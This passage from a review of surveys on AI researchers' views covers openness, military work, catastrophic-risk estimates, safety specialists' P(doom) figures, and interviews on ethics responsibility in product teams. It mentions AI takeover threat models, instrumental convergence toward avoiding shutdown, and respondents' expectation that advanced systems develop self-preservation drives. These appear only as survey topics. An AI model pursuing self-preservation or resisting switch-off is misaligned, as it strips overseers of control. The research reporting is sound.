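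When asked about seven parts of a research project, 84% of respondents said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The difference might reflect concern about misuse, since a trained model is easier to misuse than a description of one. Commercial secrecy might also explain it, but academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, which makes that less likely.

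In 2024, most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source. This doesn't necessarily mean that opinion had moved toward openness. Someone can favor open models as a rule and still allow exceptions, and respondents to the 2024 survey had to decide for themselves what "open-source" meant.

Researchers' views on military work depended on its use. Zhang and colleagues asked each respondent about two of three kinds of work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies of the country where they did research. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire at targets on their own once a person has activated them. The share was only 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for logistics, even though the question's description of logistics included transporting weapons. On average,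 respondents slightly favoured the logistics work.

Respondents who opposed a kind of work then chose from a list any actions they would take if their own organisation took it up. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of everyone asked about these weapons, which implies that about three quarters of everyone asked opposed such work. A quarter of everyone asked said they would speak out publicly.

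The question was hypothetical, and some of the options would be much easier to carry out than others. "Resign or threaten to resign" was a single option, so the 31% includes people who would have threatened to resign but stayed. But respondents had a real case in mind. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used computer vision to support military operations. In the survey, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

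Researchers apparently remained uneasy about military work. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked in 2024 how governments should change their funding for different kinds of AI, researchers were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about AI for healthcare and education.

### Safety and catastrophe

In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research, compared with 49% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, but the two surveys described safety research differently. Zhang and colleagues described it as work on making AI "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what its operator intends. Their description did not include long-term existential risks, which the 2016 survey had listed among its examples. A researcher who thought talk of extinction was silly could easily have said no in 2016 and yes in 2019.

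The milder description can't account for the whole increase in support, because AI Impacts kept existential risk among its examples in 2022 and found almost the same level of support as Zhang's team had. But it does make the increase harder to date, since part of the rise that seems to have happened by 2019 may have happened between then and 2022.

Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. About twice as many, 73%, thought automation could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

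The 36% is hard to convert into a degree of belief. One respondent might call a 1% chance plausible, while another might reserve the word for chances above 20%. Respondents also had no neutral option and were instructed to pick a side if they leaned even slightly. On the other hand, some commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something less extreme than nuclear war. Others objected to describing AI systems as making decisions, since people choose the data, the design and the uses. Michael's team concluded that the figure understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about harm from AI.

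ESPAI's respondents answered a different question, which may explain why they seem more worried. In the same year, 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which is worse than a nuclear war. AI Impacts had asked them to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and had set no time limit. The NLP researchers made no such assumption and considered only this century. An NLP researcher who feared such machines but thought they were two hundred years away could therefore disagree with the statement.

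The NLP sample was also narrow. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people who had published enough to qualify. Michael's team advertised through a mailing list, social media and flyers at a conference, and 37% of respondents heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. People from China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members.

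### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In the most original part of the NLP survey, respondents guessed what share of their field would agree with each statement. They did this after each group of statements, choosing from five bands such as 40–60%. Michael and colleagues treated each guess as the midpoint of its band and compared the average guess with the actual level of agreement.

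Respondents greatly overestimated their colleagues' confidence in *scaling*, the practice of improving AI by using more data and computing power. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did, the largest error in the survey. They also underestimated how critical their colleagues were. Two thirds agreed that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had guessed, and the share who complained about private firms' influence was more than 15 points higher than they had guessed.

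Respondents' guesses were more accurate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). About 58% agreed that understanding its possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents correctly expected a fairly even split. Those who said they were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

Some of the apparent misjudgement could come from the sample, because respondents were guessing the views of the whole field and only 5% of it replied. But the low response rate can't plausibly explain the error on scaling. Respondents guessed that 47% of the field held a view that only 17% of respondents held. For that guess to be right, about 49% of the researchers who didn't reply would have to hold it.

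These errors matter for anyone trying to track opinion over time. Michael and colleagues point out that a junior researcher may avoid a topic because they think colleagues don't value it. If enough people keep quiet for that reason, opinion in a field can seem to shift quickly when researchers have only discovered that others agree with them. Such a discovery could partly explain a rise in public statements of concern about AI.

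### Hope and worry together

Most surveys report average views of risks and benefits separately, which hides how individuals combine them. Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers. The largest group of AI scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and Bao's team called them "ambivalent". The table gives the shares that O'Donovan and colleagues report for scientists and the public.

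| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be simply positive, but also about twice as likely to see serious risks alongside the benefits. Similarly, nearly half of the optimists in ESPAI's 2023 round gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Because many practitioners are both hopeful and worried, it would be a mistake to divide them into enthusiasts and worriers.

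O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to compare the benefits of AI with its risks. About 87% said that the benefits were greater or that the two were balanced, and 9% said that the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures for the public were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes both people who see more benefit than risk and people who see an even balance, and someone who expects both great harm and great good could belong to either group.

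Researchers and the public differed more over the benefits than over the harms. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. When picking negative impacts from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from Britain. However, O'Donovan's team found no substantial differences between British researchers and the rest.

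Few of the people invited took part in this survey. O'Donovan's team offered no payment, sent two reminders and kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

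The published response rate of 7.6% is close to the 8% that Bao and colleagues got in a similar survey. But the analysis includes only 4.3% of those invited, so the views of the whole group depend almost entirely on people who are not in the data.

The view that benefits at least match risks would remain a majority view unless fewer than about 48% of the missing researchers shared it, compared with 87% of those analysed. Bias could more easily change the findings with smaller percentages. O'Donovan's team expects that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. An invitation from a department that studies science and society might appeal to researchers who care about social problems, just as critics suspect AI Impacts of attracting people who care about extinction.

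### The greatest single worry

Ratings are a poor way to find out what worries people most, because respondents can rate everything as important. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues. Almost every issue scored around 2.5. The top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance, but they scored only slightly higher than the rest. The one clear exception was competition between the United States and China, which researchers rated at 1.8 and the American public at 2.5.

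O'Donovan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to describe a single worry in their own words. They received 3,718 answers and tried to sort them with software, but this did not help. One researcher then grouped a tenth of the answers by hand, and the team revised the groups and sorted the remaining answers into about fifty categories. An answer could go into up to three categories, so some people who mentioned several worries are counted more than once.

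No single worry dominated the answers. Researchers named malicious use most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people, behind hype at 5.1%, while 1.4% wrote that nothing worried them.

Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what people do with AI, whether through malice, error, overuse or blind trust. O'Donovan's team sees this as the familiar view that the technology and its makers are neutral and the users cause the trouble. Yet two thirds would hold the creators responsible. A person can hold both views, expecting criminals to do the damage but still blaming a company that made it easy. RAI UK adds that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so it is unclear whom they had in mind and how bad they thought the results would be.

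The category for existential risk doesn't contain every answer about losing control of AI. Another 4.0% of answers fell under "alignment and control", 2.0% under "advanced AI", 1.6% under "safety" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". If no answer was counted twice, these four categories and existential risk would total 12.0%. That is a generous upper limit, because some of the answers had little to do with catastrophe. One person in the "alignment and control" category worried about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it shared our interests, which could apply to a program that approves loans. However, some people who answered about malicious use may have been thinking of engineered viruses or other weapons that could kill millions.

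The 3% figure is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers worry most about extinction or an AI takeover, but it is probably too low for how many worry most about some kind of AI catastrophe. Even at the upper limit, far fewer than half would put such fears first.

### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

The 3% in this survey is a share of people, while ESPAI's median of 5% is a probability that the middle respondent gave. If *n* people answer, *k* of them name existential risk as their main worry, and *p*ᵢ is the chance of extinction according to person *i*, the two figures are

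share naming existential risk = *k* / *n*

median estimate = the middle value of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ

Neither figure determines the other. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, and three of them worry about it most while the other 97 worry more about disinformation, jobs or privacy, the share is 3% and the median is 5%, as in the two surveys. If those three instead thought extinction 90% likely and the other 97 thought it impossible, the share would still be 3%, but the median would be zero.

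The low share for existential risk also looks less remarkable beside the other answers. Only 4.5% of researchers named bias as their main worry, and 4.0% named privacy. Researchers can think an issue important without naming it as their main worry. When Zhang's team asked for ratings, bias in criminal justice and data privacy were both among the top five issues.

A serious objection to this reconciliation is that a 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake news. Someone who sincerely believed in that chance should arguably worry about it above all else. If hardly anyone does, perhaps the people who write 5% in a questionnaire don't mean it.

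The objection has some force, since many of ESPAI's respondents had barely thought about the subject before and may have written 5% to mean "unlikely". But people seldom worry in proportion to expected deaths. They worry about things that are close, vivid and partly within their control. Many drivers who know the risk of a fatal crash, for example, worry more about being late. The low share is evidence that researchers don't think much about extinction, but only weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

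The surveys agree where they ask about similar things. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various harms deserved over the next thirty years, the spread of false information came first, as disinformation did when O'Donovan and colleagues offered a list of negative impacts. Nobody in either survey answered both questions. Surveys would contradict each other only if similar samples gave different answers to the same question, for instance if arXiv authors were asked for a probability of extinction and their median answer was near zero.

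Both teams' findings are easy to overstate. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's attention to distant, speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". Their data support the claim that extinction is not most researchers' chief concern, but don't show that researchers dismiss it. Moreover, 51% of the same respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, which fits poorly with seeing AI as a normal technology. Similarly, ESPAI's 5% shows that many researchers won't rule out disaster, but not that they are alarmed.

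### The pace of development

Researchers' views on whether AI development should slow down depend only partly on how they see the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in 2024 whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to agree and, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, to see more benefits than risks overall. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Only 5% of them did so, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

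About 77% of the AAAI members who responded put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, so giving it lower priority may not have seemed like much of a sacrifice to them.

More than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development in a survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026. This suggests that caution has grown since ESPAI's 2023 round, when only 35% preferred slower progress.

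Three differences could produce such a gap without anyone changing their mind. The new question concerned frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop, and an academic might want OpenAI to slow down while hoping that AI research in general speeds up. ESPAI had asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, which is slightly different from asking which pace they favour. And the article's summary describes the respondents only as AI researchers, which could mean conference authors, safety specialists or volunteers recruited through a campaign. The result suggests that opinion may have moved, but it is impossible to tell how far without the sample size, the list of people invited and the exact question.

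## How views differ by role, employer, gender and country

Safety specialists see a much greater danger of catastrophe than other practitioners. Researchers in companies mostly agree with those in universities. Women are more likely than men to worry about bias, and researchers who studied in Asia expect advanced AI sooner than those who studied in North America. Some of these differences have appeared in several surveys, but others are based on a single question or a handful of respondents.

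### Companies and universities

O’Donovan and colleagues compared the main worries that company and university researchers described in their own words.

| Main worry | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Hype | 7% | 4% |
| Environmental damage | 0% | 2% |

Company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Self-interest could explain this, since their salaries depend on people accepting the technology. But they also named hype more often than academics did, and hype is largely their own industry's fault. An engineer who thinks AI can do less than advertised might reasonably consider the public's fears exaggerated too.

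Employer made little difference to most other answers. Similar shares in each sector thought that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The four-point gap on whether companies need permission to train on people's work was not statistically significant.

Some of the gaps in the table may be due to chance. With about fifty categories of worry and five ways of dividing the respondents, O'Donovan's team could have made some 250 comparisons. If the team tested them all, about a dozen would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The paper also gives the same p-value, 0.00002, for three unrelated comparisons, including those on hype and the environment. This looks like a copying error. Even so, a three-point gap on hype would be unlikely to arise by chance in a sample of this size. The two-point gap on jobs is borderline.

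ESPAI's 2023 round shows a similar pattern. Academics and company researchers gave the same median chance of extinction, but company researchers were slightly more hopeful about good long-run outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that company researchers gave a median probability of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics, and 30% to a moderately good one, compared with 25%.

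Among company researchers, both surveys reached only those who publish. Companies that let staff write conference papers are probably more like universities than companies that keep their work secret are, so the true difference between companies and universities could be larger than measured.

Time in the field may matter more than employer. In ESPAI, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with at least five years in their current field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. About half of respondents had at least five years' experience, so the share among newcomers, those with less than five years, must have been around 61%. An influx of newcomers could therefore raise average concern.

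### Safety specialists

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and their average 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median among the conference authors ESPAI surveyed.

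The two figures are not directly comparable, because the summit question did not mention AI. One respondent attributed most of the danger to indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and some thought it could happen without leading to a bad future.

But the main reason for caution is how the sample was formed. Few people make a career of preventing extinction unless they already think it fairly likely, and the organisers invited leading figures from that group. One critic complained that the invitations favoured a particular cluster of opinion within AI safety, and an organiser accepted that this was fair to say of an event about existential risk. The 25% shows how worried these leaders are, but it isn't evidence that a typical machine learning researcher would reach the same figure after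 studying the subject.

Other specialists have given much lower estimates. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 15 experts on existential risk put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 4.75%. That question excluded futures where people survive but lose power, which may explain part of the difference from the 25% estimate.

When asked how the field should change its spending, 43 of the 59 summit attendees wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They may still consider such a takeover a serious danger but think it already gets a large enough share of the money.

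Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked safety researchers and other practitioners how much they agreed with the same statements. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
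| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first two statements, safety researchers' averages differ from everyone else's by more than a point, while those of academics and company staff are close together. Company staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, but the most likely to think the risks overstated. The groups are tiny. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven of the ten in the sample answered. By the same reasoning, the company figures come from 14 people.

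The gap is too large to dismiss, even with only seven people. But most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, a training programme that also funded the survey, so they may not be typical of their field.

### Staff at a frontier lab

The AI developer Anthropic surveyed its own employees in August 2026 and compared their answers with those of American adults. The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

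Selection probably explains part of this, since people who think AI is about to stall have less reason to join a frontier lab. Anthropic's employees also have a financial interest in its success and a different experience of the technology. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other American adults. People who have seen AI save that much time will naturally expect more from the next model.

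In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong in each. The staff's forecasts of faster change therefore did not come with special confidence that the economy would adapt.

The key findings concern capabilities and jobs, so they don't show whether frontier lab staff fear catastrophe more than conference authors do. They also come from one company with an unusually strong public commitment to safety, and staff at Meta or Google could have quite different expectations.

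### Does knowledge cause concern?

Safety researchers know the arguments for catastrophic risk better than their colleagues do, and they are more worried. Other practitioners might worry too if they knew the arguments. Field tested this idea by asking the 111 respondents how well they knew several concepts from safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

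Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

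These clusters are tendencies, and many people must have held beliefs from both. About 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least one in five must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

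Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more likely to see AI as hard to control. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some people may be sceptical about AI safety because they don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The strongest correlation between knowing a concept and holding one of the key beliefs was −0.30, for instrumental convergence and the belief about switching AIs off. This means familiarity with the concept accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers about that belief. Familiarity had almost no correlation with the view that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

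Field's abstract also understates how much the experts knew. It reports that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the results section, 21% knew it well or fairly well.

A few specialists could have produced most of the link between familiarity and concern. If they make up a share *w* of the sample, the correlation that comes purely from their being different is approximately

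−*w*(1 − *w*) × (gap in familiarity × gap in belief) / (spread of familiarity × spread of belief)

where spread means the standard deviation. Safety researchers were about 8% of those who answered, and they scored 1.7 points lower than the others on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, a belief with a spread of 1.19. Suppose they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher, with a spread of 1.3. The formula then gives −0.16, or about 70% of the −0.23 that Field found for this pair. Among ordinary academics and engineers, knowing more may have made very little difference.

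Even a strong correlation would not show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or worried people seek out the arguments. A third influence, such as joining a fellowship with like-minded colleagues, could also produce both the knowledge and the worry. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in ESPAI, where respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher risk estimates.

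Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to separate cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* news article that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

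This counts against the idea that a good summary of the arguments would quickly persuade sceptics. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes with an extract is also a poor test of what months of study would do. A more convincing test would be to admit applicants to an oversubscribed safety course by lottery, then compare the views of those who got a place with the views of those who didn't. Until someone does this, it is at least as plausible that concern leads people to read about safety as that reading makes them concerned.

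### Practitioners and the public

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared 175 practitioners with a representative sample of 743 Americans and with 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Respondents chose the five most important values from a list of twelve. They then rated values in specific settings, such as a clinic's system for predicting disease or a streaming service's film recommendations. They also said what developers should do when two values conflict, for example when collecting less personal data would make a system less accurate.

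Practitioners leaned towards fairness and the public towards safety. Jakesch and colleagues described a safe system as one that performs reliably and whose developers try to prevent physical, emotional and psychological harm, so the result doesn't show that the public cared more than practitioners about extinction or AI takeover.

On average, practitioners also rated the values as less important than the other groups did. They may have cared less about ethics, or they may have been slower to call everything very important because people who build such systems know that every requirement takes time or reduces accuracy. Politics could also have affected the ranking, because liberal respondents prioritised fairness more than conservative ones. If the practitioners were more liberal than the country as a whole, their preference for fairness may have had little to do with their profession.

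Another comparison suggests that practitioners and the public can make similar forecasts and still want different policies. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, and both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of being able to feel and perceive. But 41% of the public thought developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of researchers. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate the matter immediately, while researchers split almost evenly, 41% in favour and 40% against.

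AI experts also worry less than the public about job losses. In an interview about the Pew survey, Robert Wiblin reports that 56% of the American public and 25% of AI experts were highly concerned about them. Experts may be less worried because they know the technology's limits, or because their own jobs seem safer.

### Gender

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. The sample was 81% male and 18% female, so the men who named bias outnumbered the women by about two to one. If the field were half women and men's and women's views stayed the same, the share naming bias would rise from 4.5% to about 6%. A more balanced workforce would change the ranking of worries only slightly, though it might affect what product teams discuss more.

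Almost all researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but support was significantly stronger among women. Jakesch and colleagues likewise found that women rated ethical values as more important than men did, and that Black respondents rated them as more important than other groups did. Only about one in ten of their respondents was a practitioner, so these differences may not hold within the profession.

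Jakesch's team found that people who reported experiencing discrimination did not prioritise fairness more than others. This weakens the obvious explanation for the gender difference, that women have more experience of discrimination, but doesn't rule it out for AI researchers. Women in a field that is four-fifths male may have learned about biased systems from colleagues or from their own research, and a general question about discrimination would not capture that.

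Women are not simply more worried about everything, since those in ESPAI expected fewer extremes of either kind.

### Country

Respondents to ESPAI's 2023 round who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. This comparison is based on where people studied, so a graduate of a Beijing university who works in California counts under Asia. Graduates of Asian universities also expected it significantly sooner than North American graduates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference existed long before ChatGPT.

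The views on risk of those who had studied in Asia are harder to interpret. Their median chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 10%, against 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. But on the question with five long-run outcomes, Asian graduates were, if anything, more optimistic than North American graduates. Both groups gave a median of 5% to the extremely bad outcome, but the Asian graduates gave a higher median to an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%) and a lower one to a moderately bad outcome (10% against 15%).

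The doubling from 5% to 10% may reflect only a small difference in opinion. Because so many respondents gave round numbers, a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their answers. Across all regions, 47% of respondents to one extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. If that share were four points higher in one region, the region's median would be 10%, even though its answers would differ little from those elsewhere.

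These surveys provide little information about researchers in China, one of the two leading countries in AI. Of the researchers who told O'Donovan's team where they worked, about 8% (roughly 300 people) named China, but the paper gives no separate results for them. ESPAI groups China with India, Japan and the rest of Asia.

Language also narrowed the sample, since O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, to people who had published in English. Researchers who publish in English are more likely to have studied abroad or to work with Western colleagues, so they may also share more of those colleagues' concerns. English-only surveys could make national differences look smaller than they are. Coverage of most low- and middle-income countries was also thin. Of the 17% of respondents who worked in such countries, 60% were in China or India and the rest were spread over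 45 others.

### Which differences recur

The gap between safety specialists and other practitioners is the largest and appears in more than one survey, although its size depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. Two separate teams, using different questions, found women more concerned than men about fairness or ethical values in general. People who studied in Asia gave earlier forecasts in three rounds of ESPAI. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the same organisation asked nearly the same question each time, so the wording could have produced the difference in every round.

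Company researchers were slightly more relaxed or hopeful than academics in the surveys by O'Donovan, Grace and Field, but each survey measured something different, and Field's included very few company researchers. The higher extinction estimate among Asian graduates is based on one question in one survey, and a second question in the same survey does not support it. The findings on hype and on practitioners' preference for fairness also come from one survey each. Jakesch and colleagues published their survey before ChatGPT appeared, and many of today's practitioners have entered the field since, so practitioners may now rank the same twelve values differently.

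## Interviews and fieldwork in product teams

The surveys mostly miss the engineers, designers and managers who put machine learning into products. Interviewers have asked them what happens at work when someone thinks a product might do harm. Most interviewees took ethics seriously and could describe problems in their own field. Many still did little about them, because nobody in particular was responsible or because a fix would have delayed a launch. Researchers described much the same obstacles in 2025 as in 2018, although companies had created ethics jobs, reviews and tools in the meantime.

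The steps below combine accounts from different companies, because the interviewers did not follow a single concern from start to finish. The accounts also depend on what people remembered and chose to tell. Even the fieldwork took place mostly outside product teams, at public talks, industry conferences and meetings of ethics staff.

### Noticing a problem

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were. One interviewee's team, which made image-captioning software, had designed its test images to catch unfair results and found that the software often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced the error to an imbalance in the training data.

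Few teams looked for such problems so deliberately. In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after releasing a product. A software engineer told the interviewers that you learn about unfairness when "someone raises hell online". Of the respondents Holstein's team asked about their own products, 49% said their team had already found possible fairness problems, and most of the others suspected there were some, bringing the total to about nine in ten. Yet only 21% of all respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none.

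Holstein's team looked for interviewees on products that the press had criticised for bias, and people passed both the interview invitations and the survey on to colleagues. People who already cared about fairness were therefore more likely to take part, so the situation may have been worse than the results suggest.

What a team notices also depends on who is in it. The developer of the captioning software recalled complaints that it misidentified major celebrities from some countries. Adding more pictures would have helped, but nobody on the team knew what the Taiwanese celebrities looked like, so they couldn't pick the right ones.

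Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) held interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. Many said their teams looked for harm but had no formal process for doing so. An engineer would spot something by chance and discuss it with whoever sat nearby. A problem that nobody mentions goes unrecorded, so interviews can't show how often teams miss one.

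### Finding someone responsible

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 who did some work on responsible AI. One said that colleagues responded to the subject by asking "Whose job is this?" Fourteen of the 26 worked on it alone, and 11 did so as volunteers, outside their official job. Some volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

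By then, some companies had put particular people in charge of ethics. *Owning Ethics* (2019) calls them "ethics owners", because technology companies say that the person responsible for a project "owns" it. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and attended meetings of ethics owners. Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their roles existed, but they struggled to say how their companies defined ethics or where in the hierarchy it belonged. Legal staff, product designers, content moderators and researchers all did related work, and it was unclear which executive an ethics owner should report to.

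Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley also limited what ethics owners could do: that talented engineers are the best judges of ethical problems, that such problems have technical solutions, and that the market decides what a company can afford. An ethics owner who works within these beliefs will tend to propose a checklist or a piece of software, because engineers are used to both. That makes it easy to avoid asking whether the company should build the product at all. The 17 interviews show that ethics owners often reasoned this way, but it is harder to tell from them whether these beliefs or a lack of authority held the ethics owners back.

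Engineers often saw responsibility as belonging largely to others. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, a third each from universities, public bodies and private companies. All regarded ethics as a critical part of their work but accepted only part of the responsibility for it. They said laws, employers and clients set the limits, while users and the learning systems shaped what happened after release. One participant relied on the high ethical standards in a company motto but couldn't remember what the motto stood for.

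The practitioners had little say over a product's purpose but a good deal over its details. Clients seldom understood the models, so engineers settled many trade-offs alone, and some worried that they had chosen badly. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, published in 2019, reports interviews with developers whose attitudes were similarly mixed. They wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users. One who worked on healthcare felt more directly responsible for users' well-being, apparently because physical injury was possible.

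These findings don't necessarily contradict the survey by O'Donovan's team, in which two-thirds of researchers said that whoever builds an AI system should be responsible for its effects. An engineer can agree with that statement while thinking of the company, or of a colleague who works closer to the customer, rather than themselves.

Dividing work between companies can also leave no one taking responsibility for harm. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects. Software developers usually divide a system into modules so that they can use or repair one part without knowing how the others work. This saves a lot of work, but it also encourages developers to think that harm arises in someone else's module.

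One engineer had built a machine translation demo from existing components. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the system. An academic who had developed a general method for improving models thought it was no easier to misuse than any other method. A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers dealt with the users.

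Each position is fairly reasonable by itself, since a person who invents a general method can't inspect every use of it. But if everyone in the chain reasons this way, nobody corrects the translations. Widder and Nafus also point out that these developers had more choice than they acknowledged. The translation engineer, for example, could have checked the components for problems before using them.

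### Meeting a deadline or a metric

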